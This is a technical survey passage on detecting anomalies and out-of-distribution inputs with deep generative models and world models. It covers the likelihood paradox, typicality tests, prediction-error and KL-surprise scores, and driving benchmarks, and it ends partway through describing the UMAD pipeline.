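A model can assign a higher likelihood, meaning a higher probability density, to unfamiliar images than to images like those it was trained on. Low likelihood is therefore an unreliable sign of an unfamiliar image, even though densities must integrate to one, so a model that raises the density of its training images has to lower it somewhere else. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reports an example with Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow converts an image into Gaussian noise through reversible steps, which makes its exact density easy to compute. Glow was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then scored new CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers from SVHN. The photographs averaged 3.46 bits per pixel value and the house numbers 2.39,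 where a lower figure means a higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits, which means that, by these averages, a house number had roughly $2^{3300}$ times the density of a new CIFAR-10 photograph.

Flagging images with low likelihood works far worse than guessing here. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) reports an AUROC below 10%, where guessing would give 50%. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same inversion in PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from earlier ones, and in variational autoencoders, the usual encoders of world models. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models did not help. A Glow trained on house numbers did give photographs a lower likelihood, so the inversion runs only one way. Images of a single uniform colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.59 bits per value.

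*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) traces the inversion to what flows learn. A flow's layers repeatedly hide some pixels and predict them from the rest, and accurate predictions raise the likelihood. A flow trained on pictures of clothing predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits equally well, because in both a pixel usually resembles its neighbours. Dreamer-style world models have no such layers, so the explanation applies to them only by analogy, though their image networks can also exploit the resemblance between neighbouring pixels.

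A theorem from the same work applies to any model that assigns densities. For any trained density and any finite list of unfamiliar images, there is another density that has the same values on the training images, and so the same training loss, but is arbitrarily high on the listed images. Maximum-likelihood training gives no reason to prefer either density. The outcome depends on the network's architecture and the training procedure, neither of which need match a human sense of what is unusual. Longer training does not solve the problem. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that partly trained flows detect unfamiliar images better than fully trained ones in most cases.

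Even a perfect model can rank images wrongly. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, show this with a standard identity. If unfamiliar images come from a distribution $Q$, their average score under a model $p_\theta$ is

$$\mathbb E_{x\sim Q}[-\ln p_\theta(x)]=\mathrm{KL}[\,Q\,\|\,p_\theta\,]+H(Q).$$

The divergence grows as $Q$ departs from what the model learned, which is what a detector should measure. The entropy $H(Q)$, however, depends only on how varied the unfamiliar images are. Suppose a model has learned sunny street scenes perfectly, and these have an entropy of 3,000 nats. Scenes in dense fog have an entropy of 1,000 nats and a divergence of 500 from the model. Adding the two terms gives an average score of 1,500 for fog and 3,000 for sunshine, so the detector does not flag the fog. The identity also holds for predictions of the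 next frame given the past, so it applies directly to a world model's log-probability score.

### The same event in other coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raise a more basic objection. Whether an event is an anomaly should not depend on the coordinates in which a computer stores it, but its density does. An invertible change of coordinates $z=f(x)$ gives the new density

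$$p_Z(z)=p_X(x)\,\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}.$$

The density falls where $f$ stretches space and rises where $f$ compresses it. Suppose a traffic model gives a gap of 10 m a density of 0.02 per metre and a gap of 50 m a density of 0.01 per metre. Stereo cameras measure a quantity proportional to the reciprocal of distance. If we describe the gap $x$ by $z=1/x$ instead, each density is multiplied by $x^2$, giving 2 for the 10 m gap and 25 for the 50 m gap. The change of coordinate makes the shorter gap less normal than the longer one, although the traffic is the same.

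Le Lan and Dinh prove that some change of coordinates can produce almost any ranking of the points by density. A change of coordinates can even swap the densities of a normal and an abnormal point while the overall distribution remains the same standard Gaussian. This applies directly to detectors that score the density of latent vectors. LeWorldModel, for example, pushes its latent vectors towards a Gaussian, but that alone does not place anomalies in the tails. Training selects an encoder's coordinates for compression or prediction, so they may not suit a detector, even though nobody designs an encoder to hide anomalies. The KL divergence between a world model's beliefs before and after a frame avoids this problem because it has the same value in all coordinates.

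Researchers disagree about how much of the problem comes from density itself and how much from badly fitted models. If images of house numbers lay entirely outside the distribution of photographs, a perfect model would give them zero density. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem therefore accept that poor fit may be part of the explanation. Le Lan and Dinh argue that even the slightest Gaussian noise in the images makes the two distributions overlap.

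### The densest point is not a typical one

A standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions is densest at the origin, yet its samples practically never fall near it. A sample's squared distance from the origin is the sum of 1,000 squared values that average 1 each. The distance is therefore about $\sqrt{1000}\approx 31.6$, and nearly all samples lie between 29 and 34. The region around the origin has a high density but so little volume that it holds almost no probability. The negative log density,

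$$\tfrac12\|x\|^2+500\ln 2\pi,$$

is about 919 nats at the origin and about 1,419 for a sample, with a standard deviation of 22. A detector that raises an alarm for high values would treat the origin as the most normal point of all.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suspect that image models behave the same way. A model trained on pictures of clothing gave its highest density to an all-black image, but never generated one. The geometry applies directly to a world model that predicts a Gaussian over many pixels or latent entries. If 1,000 pixels each carry noise of unit variance, the total squared error is normally around 1,000, and a camera fault that smoothed away the noise would push it far below its normal range.

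### Corrections to the likelihood

A typicality test therefore raises an alarm when the score is too far from its normal average in either direction. The origin of the Gaussian differs from that average by 500 nats, or 22 standard deviations, so the test flags it. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test of Nalisnick and colleagues flagged 42% of two-image batches of house numbers and every ten-image batch, with false alarms on about 1% of normal batches. The test fails when unfamiliar images have the usual likelihood. A Glow trained on celebrity faces gave CIFAR-10 photographs almost the same distribution of scores as new faces, so no threshold can separate them. Testing in batches also works less well for a car, because ten consecutive frames hold much less evidence than ten separate images.

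Likelihood ratios compare the model with a second model $r$ of some broader background. The average of $\ln r(x)-\ln p_\theta(x)$ over unfamiliar images is

$$\mathrm{KL}[\,Q\,\|\,p_\theta\,]-\mathrm{KL}[\,Q\,\|\,r\,],$$

so the entropy cancels. The ratio also stays the same in all coordinates. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) reports better detection of unfamiliar bacteria from their DNA, and of unfamiliar images. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) replaces the second model with an ordinary image compressor. For models trained on CIFAR-10, it found a correlation stronger than −0.9 between an image's likelihood and its complexity, measured by its compressed size. Subtracting that size from the score, with both in bits, takes away the advantage of plain images. The price, as Le Lan and Dinh point out,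 is that the choice of background is a guess about what anomalies look like.

Kim and Yoon correct the ranking by adding noise to each image before the flow scores it. They use a pretrained recognition network to measure how closely the image resembles stored training images, and add stronger noise when the resemblance is weaker. This worked on ten pairs of datasets. Detection was about as good when they gave the flow only noise of the same strength, without the image, so all the information about content had come from the recognition network.

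*Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) reports a compatible result, in which a diffusion model working on pixels still ranked house numbers above photographs. The same kind of model reached an average AUROC of 93.2% on features from DINOv2, a large pretrained vision network, but only 63.8% on features from MAE, which learns by filling in hidden patches of pixels. Simple nearest-neighbour distance did about equally well on DINOv2 features, at 93.1%, so the representation mattered more than the density model. By analogy, a density score on a world model's latent state depends on what that state represents. The MAE result suggests that such scores may work poorly for Dreamer-type models, whose states also come from training to reproduce pixels.

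### How an autoencoder copies what it never saw

Reconstruction error roughly measures how far an input lies from the images that the decoder can produce. Training ensures that the decoder can produce normal images, but not that it can produce only those. In the earlier linear example, the decoder can produce every point on the infinite line $y=x$, so (1000, 1000) gets a lower error than (0.4, 0.6), which is close to the normal data. The failures that Bouman and Heskes found in non-linear autoencoders can have a similar cause. Networks built from rectified linear units, a very common design, are linear within each of many regions, and the outermost regions extend without limit. If an autoencoder reconstructs inputs accurately along some direction at the edge of its data, it may continue to do so arbitrarily far from the data in that direction.

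With images, the usual problem is recombination. A convolutional autoencoder builds a picture from small local patterns such as edges, folds and plain surfaces. A sofa on the motorway is a new arrangement of patterns the network has learned from car bodies, awnings and shadows. If the latent vector is large enough to encode that arrangement, the decoder can rebuild the sofa. An engineer can narrow the vector until the decoder can no longer do so, but ordinary detail then disappears too, like the cyclist missing from MILE's reconstruction, and every cyclist raises the score. There may be no width that removes the sofa without also removing the cyclist. When Kirichenko and colleagues narrowed the networks inside their flows, the change was enough to rank digits below clothing, but house numbers still ranked slightly above celebrity faces.

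Squared error is also lower for plain objects. A decoder may make only a small error on a concrete block in the road but a larger one on a normal hedge, because the hedge has thousands of leaves. These weaknesses apply to any world model that decodes pixels.

### Blown leaves and an overturned lorry

A forecast cannot simply copy the frame, but prediction error makes two opposite mistakes of its own. Suppose that a quantity has true mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and a world model predicts the mean $\hat\mu$. The expected squared error is

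$$\mathbb E\big[(x-\hat\mu)^2\big]=(\mu-\hat\mu)^2+\sigma^2 .$$

Only $(\mu-\hat\mu)^2$ reflects a mistake by the model. Blown leaves and spray from wheels have a large $\sigma^2$ however long the model trains, so these ordinary events score high. Researchers who study curiosity call this the noisy-TV problem. An agent rewarded for prediction errors will stop exploring a maze when it finds a television showing random pictures, because it can never learn to predict them.

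Conversely, an overturned lorry lying still across the motorway is abnormal but may cause little surprise. Seen from 200 m by a camera 1,920 pixels wide with a 90-degree view, a lorry 10 m long covers about 48 pixels. If the car travels at 108 km/h and records 30 frames a second, the image of the lorry widens by only a quarter of a pixel per frame, so the prediction error may never jump. If the lorry appears suddenly behind a bend, the jump may look much like the one a parked car would cause. Once the lorry is in the latent state, the model can predict it using only the rule that still objects stay still, which it has learned from buildings and parked cars.

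The table gives average scores for the brightness of one image patch, assuming that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 for the road and the lorry and 5 for the leaves, and that the model predicts all three correctly.

| Average score | Empty road | Blown leaves | Overturned lorry at rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.25 | 25 | 0.25 |
| Squared error divided by predicted variance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
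| Negative log density (nats) | 0.73 | 3.03 | 0.73 |

Dividing by the predicted variance removes the false alarm about the leaves, but a child stepping out of a windblown hedge then scores lower than one stepping out from behind a wall. Dreamer-type models tend to overestimate randomness, which makes this worse. The log density still includes the entropy of the leaves, so it does not correct the error. Subtracting the predicted entropy would correct it, and amounts to a typicality test for a single moment. The KL divergence is unaffected by the leaves only if the latent state omits them. If the encoder records where each leaf is, every frame changes the model's estimate of the latent state.

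Ensembles handle the leaves better, though they need many examples of them. After enough training, all the networks predict the same wide distribution and their disagreement approaches zero.

The lorry is a harder case because its scores in the table match those of the empty road. Ensemble members may disagree if the lorry's latent vector is unlike any in training, but they share an encoder and may all have learned the same rule about still objects. An unusual appearance can still sometimes disturb a prediction. When Ward and colleagues recoloured the block in a simulated pushing task, the world model's predicted uncertainty generally rose. Reconstruction error and latent density measure appearance more directly, but they bring back the problems of copying and density.

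A predicted distribution that is too simple causes a further error. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives an example in which a single Gaussian peaks exactly at the centre of the data, where there are no data points. If vans at a fork always turn left or right, a world model that predicts a single Gaussian will give the lowest surprise score to a van that drives straight into the barrier. A mixture of several outcomes, like the one in Ha and Schmidhuber's memory network, can avoid this.

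### Anomalies in the training data

All these arguments allow the training data to be perfectly normal. Recordings from a large fleet are not, as Bogdoll and colleagues warn, and nobody can check every frame. Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of the training frames shows overturned lorries. A perfect model of the mixture gives such a frame at least $\varepsilon$ times the density that a model of overturned lorries alone would give it, so

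$$-\ln p_{\text{train}}(x)\;\le\;-\ln p_{\text{lorry}}(x)+\ln\frac1\varepsilon .$$

If one frame in 10,000 shows an overturned lorry, its rarity adds at most 9.2 nats to the score. Normal scores in the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian already vary by 22 nats, so a difference of 9 would be hard to distinguish from normal variation. The bound applies to world models that assign densities, as long as they fit their data perfectly. Real networks may learn rare patterns less well, which could raise the scores of those patterns, but this effect weakens with more data because a billion frames would contain 100,000 examples at the same rate.

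Contamination can also raise the threshold. In the earlier example, the threshold was the 95th smallest of 99 calibration scores. If five of those runs contain unnoticed anomalies that score higher than all the others, the threshold equals the lowest of the five scores, and a new anomaly with that score raises no alarm.

Ward and colleagues avoid the problem by training only on normal runs. This is practical when a robot repeats one task and somebody records whether it succeeded. The simulator that Bogdoll and colleagues propose gives the same control over driving data, but every real street may then differ from what the model was trained on. An engineer could instead train a model on the fleet data, discard the frames with the highest prediction errors and train again. This would remove many of the frames that show blown leaves and keep those that show overturned lorries.

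### When a high score does indicate an anomaly

Let $\pi$ be the share of moments that are abnormal, $h$ the share of these that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of normal moments that it flags. By Bayes' rule, the precision of the alarms is

$$\frac{\pi h}{\pi h+(1-\pi)f}.$$

A high score reliably indicates an anomaly only when $f$, the fraction of normal minutes flagged, is small compared with $\pi h$, where $\pi$ is the fraction of minutes that are abnormal and $h$ is the fraction of those that the detector catches. If one minute in 10,000 is abnormal and the detector catches half of these, it must flag fewer than about one normal minute in 20,000 for most alarms to be correct.

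Keeping $f$ that low requires training data that cover the ordinary events of the place and season in which the system operates. The score must also allow for how complex and random each scene normally is, and the threshold must come from normal runs exchangeable with the present ones. A high $h$ requires training data that leave out what people count as abnormal, a latent state that preserves whatever makes the event abnormal, and a model that does not generalize so well that it copies or predicts the event anyway. A detector can meet the conditions on $f$, so that nearly all its alarms are correct, and still miss the overturned lorry.

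## Experiments with reinforcement learning agents

Tests with reinforcement learning agents show how much these problems matter in practice. They are also among the easiest a detector will face, because the researcher chooses what the agent encounters in training, changes one thing afterward, and knows when the change becomes visible.

### A threshold recomputed at every step

Zollicoffer and colleagues look for novelties, which they define as sudden and permanent changes in how an environment looks or behaves. Their detector uses DreamerV2, whose latent state consists of a memory $h_t$ and a code $z_t$ for the present moment. Like other Dreamer models, it can predict $z_t$ with or without the current frame $o_t$. It can also do so without its memory, if the researcher substitutes an empty one, $h_0$. Write $P$ for the best-informed belief, $p(z_t\mid h_t,o_t)$. The bound then follows in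 four steps:

1. Training reduces the surprise, $\mathrm{KL}[P\,\|\,p(z_t\mid h_t)]$, so on familiar frames it should stay below some small $\epsilon$.
2. To measure how much the frame helps a model that has no memory, Zollicoffer and colleagues take the difference $H[P,\,p(z_t\mid h_0)]-H[P,\,p(z_t\mid h_0,o_t)]$. Here $H[P,Q]$ is the cross-entropy, the average of $-\ln Q$ over samples from $P$.
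3. A cross-entropy equals the entropy of $P$ plus the divergence of $P$ from $Q$. The entropy cancels, which leaves $B_t=\mathrm{KL}[P\,\|\,p(z_t\mid h_0)]-\mathrm{KL}[P\,\|\,p(z_t\mid h_0,o_t)]$.
4. The detector raises an alarm when the surprise exceeds $B_t$.

Moving one term across gives the condition for no alarm:

$$\mathrm{KL}[P\,\|\,p(z_t\mid h_t)]+\mathrm{KL}[P\,\|\,p(z_t\mid h_0,o_t)]\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}[P\,\|\,p(z_t\mid h_0)].$$

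The three terms measure how much the model loses by dropping the frame, the memory, and both. In familiar surroundings the memory and the frame largely agree, so the model loses little by dropping only one of them but a lot by dropping both.

Suppose that $z_t$ were simply the gap to the car ahead, and that with neither memory nor frame the model predicts 30 m with a standard deviation of 10 m. (DreamerV2's real code consists of 32 variables with 32 possible values each.)

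| Situation | Belief from both | Memory only | Frame only | Surprise | Bound $B_t$ | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 20 ± 1 m | 21 ± 1 m | 20 ± 2 m | 0.5 | 2.0 | no |
| The gap suddenly shrinks | 14 ± 1 m | 21 ± 1 m | 14 ± 2 m | 24.5 | 2.8 | yes |
| An odd frame that the encoder misreads without memory | 20 ± 1 m | 21 ± 1 m | 28 ± 2 m | 0.5 | −6.0 | yes |

In the last row, the surprise is as low as in ordinary traffic, but the bound is negative. A divergence cannot be negative, so a negative bound always triggers an alarm.

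The method needs no tuned threshold because the same network produces both of the quantities being compared, in the same units, at every step. Zollicoffer and colleagues wanted to avoid a threshold because choosing one requires some idea of how large the anomalies will be. Without it, however, an engineer has no setting for trading missed changes against false alarms.

The bound is also not guaranteed to hold. The proof covers an ideal model whose surprise is zero on normal data. The condition then reduces to $B_t\ge 0$, which holds whenever the frame is informative on average. A real model still has some surprise on normal data, and the derivation assumes that $B_t$ exceeds it. Zollicoffer and colleagues add that KL divergence is not a distance metric, so the inequality can fail when nothing has changed.

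### Which changes the bound caught

The tests covered a small grid world with a locked door, four Atari games and four simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite, all of which the agents observed as images. Zollicoffer and colleagues trained an agent in each normal environment, then changed the environment and ran the agent for 300 episodes per test without retraining it.

They compared the bound with two detectors whose thresholds they tuned for each environment. One measures the pixel difference between the images the model decodes before and after it receives the frame. The other, the Recurrent Implicit Quantile Network (RIQN), is an ensemble of five predictors that learns from a million normal transitions and raises an alarm when errors accumulate. The table gives selected average delays, in steps.

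| Change | Bound | Pixel difference | RIQN | AUROC of the surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cars become invisible | ≤ 0.01 | 2.3 | 2.9 | ≥ 99% |
| SeaQuest: oxygen never runs out | ≤ 0.01 | 3.7 | 16.0 | ≥ 99% |
| Walker: strong image noise | 1.5 | 21.1 | 2.1 | 91% |
| Kangaroo: player jumps to another floor | 9.9 | 85.2 | 166.3 | 79% |
| Cart-pole: heavier pole | 51.9 | 45.4 | 6.2 | 80% |
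| Boxing: one arm stops working | 52.6 | 22.5 | 347.5 | 71% |
| Quadruped: strongly damped joints | 112.9 | 52.9 | 103.0 | 51% |

In the unchanged environments, the bound's false-alarm rate never exceeded 1%. RIQN averaged about 28% on the simulated bodies and 31% on Atari, and reached 52% in the grid world. Its short delay on the cart-pole is therefore weak evidence of fast detection, since a detector that raises frequent false alarms is likely to raise one soon after a change by chance. Even a 1% rate could be too high for a car. If the rate applies to single steps, a detector checking 30 camera frames a second could raise up to 18 false alarms a minute.

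The bound worked best when the change was visible in a single frame or immediately broke a rule of the game, and worst when the change was in mechanics. Surprise detected the quadruped's damped joints no better than guessing. This is probably because damping alters each movement only slightly, and each one-step prediction starts from the latest frame, so the small errors don't add up.

The AUROC figures are calculated from the surprise alone, so they do not measure how well the bound works as a threshold. In Boxing, the surprise separated normal from changed play better than the pixel difference did (71% against 61%), yet the bound took more than twice as long to raise an alarm. A tuned threshold on the same surprise might have been faster.

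Results also depended on the kind of world model. On Freeway, a version of the bound for IRIS, a transformer-based world model, took 3 to 13 steps to detect the same three changes that the DreamerV2 version detected immediately. The bound cannot work with a diffusion model that generates images directly, because such a model has no latent beliefs to compare.

In one test, Zollicoffer and colleagues disabled the goal in the grid world and counted only contact with the fake goal as novel. The detector was only 49% accurate. It most often raised its first alarm when the agent looked back through an open door. That view had always been possible, but the agent had rarely seen it because it was trained to walk from left to right. Accuracy rose to 91% after training from both sides of the door.

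### Errors that build up over several steps

Small prediction errors can grow over a longer forecast. Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, had DreamerV3 predict 16 steps ahead and averaged the error once those steps had passed. The error rose when they increased gravity by half for a simulated walking figure. It also peaked when they hit a real 600-gram quadcopter with a broomstick, although errors fluctuated more throughout the real flight than in simulation.

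A test with a simulated robot arm shows how hard it is to choose one threshold for a whole task. Domberg and Schildbach tripled the gear ratio of the elbow while the arm held a ball at its target, and the smoothed error rose from about 0.4 to about 1.0. But the error had peaked at about 1.5 earlier in the same run, during the normal pick-up of the ball. Any fixed threshold low enough to catch the defect would also have flagged the pick-up.

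Some of their other changes did not stand out from noise in the average error, though they were often clear in single variables. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), Domberg and Schildbach therefore also track the error in predicted reward. Retraining starts when either error is more than three standard deviations from its recent mean. They tested this on a real model car by putting socks on its rear wheels. The car sometimes spun in corners and its reward fell by about 20%, but the average observation error barely changed. The error in the car's predicted rate of turning was large, but averaging it with the errors in the other variables had hidden it.

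### Switching off a faulty sensor

A high score can also indicate which input to ignore. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, use the KL surprise for this in DreamerV3 agents with several sensors. At each step their algorithm does the following:

1. It gives the model one sensor at a time, with the others blanked out, and records the surprise.
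2. It ranks the sensors from most to least surprising.
3. It starts again with all sensors and removes them one by one in that order, recording the surprise each time.
4. Of all the latent states computed on the way, it passes the one with the least surprise to the policy.

With seven sensors, this method tries 14 combinations instead of all 128, and in the driving tests it usually did about as well as trying every combination. A missing sensor would count as an unexpected event for an ordinary world model, so training blanks out random sensors to prepare the model for missing sensors.

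The tests used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and Safety Gymnasium, in which simulated robots reach goals while avoiding hazards. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues corrupted the inputs with random pixel noise, glare, flickering brightness or contrast, blocked regions, colour fringes and delayed frames. In CARLA, they let up to five sensors fail while the car handled a stop sign, a right turn and a four-lane road. The ordinary agent's score often fell to around zero or below, while the agent that rejected sensors with surprising readings usually lost little. On pixel noise, it matched an agent trained on such noise.

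Every method struggled with delayed frames, and scores fell almost steadily as the delay grew. This fits the weakness of surprise as a score, since a frame from half a second ago looks normal. Heavy pixel noise also caused sharp drops on the four-lane road. The tests were easier than driving on a real road, because at least one sensor always stayed intact and four of the seven CARLA inputs were overhead maps that the simulator drew for the agent.

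An agent with a single sensor can't switch to another, so it rejects bad frames and acts on the model's predictions until a good frame arrives. The main version of this method scores frames by reconstruction error with an empty memory and sets the threshold five standard deviations from the normal average. This version beat the unmodified agent, a standard image filter and a more noise-resistant world model on the four-lane road.

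Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues also tried two other ways to decide which frames to reject. One was the KL surprise. The other was an image classifier that had learned from 200,000 examples to recognize pixel noise. These are the average driving scores with three quarters of the frames corrupted:

| Rejection method | Pixel noise | Blocked regions | Colour fringes | Flicker | Glare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
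| KL surprise | 242 | 276 | 106 | 72 | 100 |
| Trained classifier | 572 | 484 | −188 | −466 | −578 |

The classifier did far better than the normality model on the noise it had learned and on blocked regions, but far worse on the other three corruptions. Scores varied widely between runs, but this pattern suggests that a normality model is the better choice when the faults can't be listed in advance.

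A test on Cosmos, NVIDIA's diffusion-based video model, measured the quality of generated video. Three quarters of the frames in a clip of a robot pouring liquid were corrupted, and rejecting bad frames raised the average quality score from 0.755 to 0.810. The test involved no driving and had no alarm to evaluate.

The results of these experiments don't include how often the method rejected a working sensor. This matters because the method treats surprising data as wrong, and KL surprise alone cannot distinguish a broken camera from a working one pointed at something new. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van and the camera registers this before the lidar does, the camera's input is more surprising, and the algorithm may discard it just when an anomaly detector would have to raise an alarm.

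### A separate detector for DINO-WM

DINO-WM is a world model that predicts how the features of a pretrained vision network, DINOv2, will change after an action. It outputs a single prediction with no measure of confidence. A planner that searches thousands of candidate action sequences may therefore choose one for which the prediction is wrong.

Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, add a variational autoencoder trained on the features of the same images as the world model. The autoencoder produces a reconstruction $y_i$ of each state $\hat z_i$ that the world model predicts, and the reconstruction error serves as a novelty score. The planner then minimizes

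$$\|\hat z_{T}-z_{\text{goal}}\|^2+w\sum_{i}\|y_i-\hat z_i\|^2,$$

where both terms are averages over the entries of the feature vector and $w$ sets the weight of novelty.

Jing and Boularias tested the detector on simulated robot tasks with deliberately small training sets. It reduced the Chamfer distance, which compares the final positions of all particles with the goal positions, by 7% for pushing grains, 27% for pushing a rope and 42% for moving a cloth. Each figure comes from five scenes and uses the best of the penalty weights tried for that task. With a weight of 0.125, the result for grains was worse than without the detector. Jing and Boularias report no hit rate or false-alarm rate, so their results show that the penalty can improve planning but not how reliably the detector recognizes unfamiliar states.

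Jing and Boularias compared their detector only with no detector at all, so the experiment does not show that a world model's native scores, those computed from its own outputs, are ineffective. DINO-WM lacks a warning before the planner acts, and prediction error cannot provide one.

An ensemble of predictors is the usual way to supply one. Khan and Šiljak (2026) tested this on DINO-WM in *Nothing to Disagree About*, using a simulated task where a disc pushes a T-shaped block. They changed the physics partway through each of 200 runs and compared each run with an otherwise identical run without the change. In the table, 1 means no difference.

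| Change | Error in the block's predicted position | Prediction error in latent space | Ensemble disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| Higher friction between disc and block | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Sudden shove | 11.2 | 5.08 | 1.00 |

On the slippery floor, the model's errors nearly tripled, but the ensemble members disagreed less than before. Disagreement could not have reacted at the moment of the shove, because the shove was not yet in the ensemble's input, but two steps later it had fallen to 0.74. Disagreement rose most, to 1.13, when Khan and Šiljak changed only the lighting. With thresholds set for 5% false alarms, prediction error flagged 85% of the largest shoves and disagreement flagged 6%.

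Khan and Šiljak traced the problem to the predictor, which makes almost no use of motion. It receives three past frames, but when they replaced these with copies of the current frame, which removes all motion, its error changed by at most a few percent. All the training data had the same friction, so the predictor could fit it without learning how the block slides. Every ensemble member has the same flaw, so adding more is unlikely to help. Their ensemble had only three members and much less training than the published DINO-WM, but the published model also made almost no use of motion.

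*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) reports a similar result for DreamerV3, so the problem is not limited to DINO-WM. In its experiment, a slippery zone made a simulated car travel 1.5 times as fast as in training. Ensemble disagreement stayed low across the map, and a safety filter that relied on it let the car hit an obstacle. The latent prediction error, however, rose as soon as the car entered the zone, and a filter that became more cautious as this error grew steered the car away in time.

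Together, these experiments support prediction error more than the other native scores. It responded to most changes in physics, though not always when averaged over all variables. Disagreement and the added autoencoder can give a score in advance, but both mainly measure whether a state resembles the training data, so they can miss a slippery floor that looks familiar.

### Without a reward or a policy

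The detectors depend little on reinforcement learning, since neither the bound nor DINO-WM's training uses rewards. But the experiments with them rely on an agent in four ways that do not apply to a car or a fixed camera.

A reinforcement learning agent's policy chooses its actions, and usually the same policy produced much of the training data. In a car, the driver or planner would choose the actions instead, and a surveillance camera takes none. Unfamiliar actions can make predictions worse even when nothing in the surroundings is unusual. When Khan and Šiljak gave their model unfamiliar action sequences, its physical error after ten steps was 2.6 times as large, so an update to a car's planner might look like an anomaly on the road. The experiments partly cover this change in the source of actions, since Khan and Šiljak used a scripted controller and Jing and Boularias trained on random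 actions. None of the experiments used actions recorded from people.

What counts as normal also depends on the agent's behaviour, as the view through the open door showed. This can be useful if the policy and the world model learned from the same data, as Domberg and Schildbach assume, because a large prediction error then suggests that the situation is unfamiliar to the policy too. The inference fails for a planner developed separately, which may handle a scene that the world model predicts badly, or crash in one that it predicts well. Cao and Bansal come closest to this case with a filter that supervises a separate policy. They tested the filter in simulation and on hardware.

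The scenes in these experiments vary far less than those on real roads. Freeway shows the same road in every episode, and each simulated body moves in one setting. A false-alarm rate below 1% is much easier to reach in such scenes than in a city where the weather, traffic and roadworks change every day. The CARLA tests are the closest to real driving, but they cover only three tasks and test corrupted sensors, not strange objects or behaviour. The experiments therefore barely test detection in scenes as varied as real roads.

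An agent's success gives researchers a way to check whether an alarm mattered. The fall in reward revealed the effect of the socks when the average prediction error did not. Unlimited oxygen in SeaQuest makes the game easier, yet the bound flagged it immediately. Outside reinforcement learning there is no such measure. The model's own reward forecasts cannot replace it, because Berger and colleagues found that Dreamer-type models systematically overestimate reward in long imagined sequences. The randomness of an agent's choices is no substitute either, because Zollicoffer and colleagues found only a weak relation between it and the world model's surprise. To check whether an alarm was right, engineers need human labels or recorded outcomes such as collisions, and none of these experiments tests a detector against labels from real traffic.

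## Benchmarks of strange objects on the road

A year after proposing that one world model could do the work of five detectors, Bogdoll and colleagues tested part of the idea on simulated streets. Their system, UMAD (Unsupervised Mask-Level Anomaly Detection), looks for objects that do not belong on the road, such as a cow or an old television. It had few predecessors. Bogdoll's doctoral dissertation, *Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2025), surveys 39 detectors for driving. Twenty-four of them use camera images, and none of those predicts future frames. The only four predictive detectors in the survey work on more abstract data.

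### A benchmark that defines normality first

Driving researchers usually define normality by the classes of Cityscapes, a labelled collection of street photographs, and treat anything outside the list as an anomaly. This suits a network that learned those classes from labels. A world model learns from raw recordings, however, and nobody knows everything they contain. AnoVox, a benchmark that Bogdoll and others built in the CARLA simulator, therefore defines normality through the training data. The definition covers

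- the recording car, with its sensors and its way of driving;
- the surroundings, meaning the area, the weather and the time of day;
- the other road users and how they behave.

Training drives stay within these limits, and test drives add something outside them. AnoVox has 178 foreign objects, including 33 animals and 53 household items. Most are placed near the middle of a lane.

Keeping the rest of a test drive normal takes some care. An object in the lane causes a traffic jam, so the simulator reroutes the other cars. Rerouted cars drive differently from those in the training data. AnoVox labels them separately so that an evaluator can discount alarms about them. Bogdoll also had to remove test drives in which pedestrians were hit by accident.

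AnoVox meets the three conditions that Bogdoll and colleagues set in 2023. Its anomalies are out-of-distribution by construction, which makes detection easier in one respect. On a real road, a detector would also encounter harmless novelties, as well as anomalies that had accidentally been included in its training data.

For UMAD, Bogdoll and colleagues generated 16 scenarios of 200 frames each, in different towns and weather. Every scenario contains a static anomaly, such as an animal standing on the street. The world model received every tenth frame, a total of 320 images from just over five minutes of driving. The test included no odd behaviour and no entirely normal drives.

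### From reconstruction to anomaly map

UMAD's world model is MUVO, the only published driving world model whose code and weights were available at the time. Its latent state has the same two parts as PlaNet's. Its inputs are a camera image, up to 60,000 lidar points, the planned route and the car's acceleration and steering. It can decode the latent state into camera images, lidar points and a three-dimensional grid of occupied space. Bogdoll describes its training set as 300,000 CARLA frames from four towns in four kinds of weather, with no anomalies.

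UMAD handles each test frame in five steps:

1. MUVO encodes the sensor data and decodes a copy of the camera image.
2. Four measures compare this copy with the real image: absolute error, squared error, structural similarity and the perceptual difference. For the perceptual difference, UMAD uses a network that learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.
3. The temporal difference compares MUVO's earlier predictions of the frame with the copy from step 1.
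4. UMAD normalizes the five resulting maps and adds them up, using weights that sum to one.
5. A segmentation network divides the image into regions called masks, ideally one per object. Every pixel then receives the average score of its mask.

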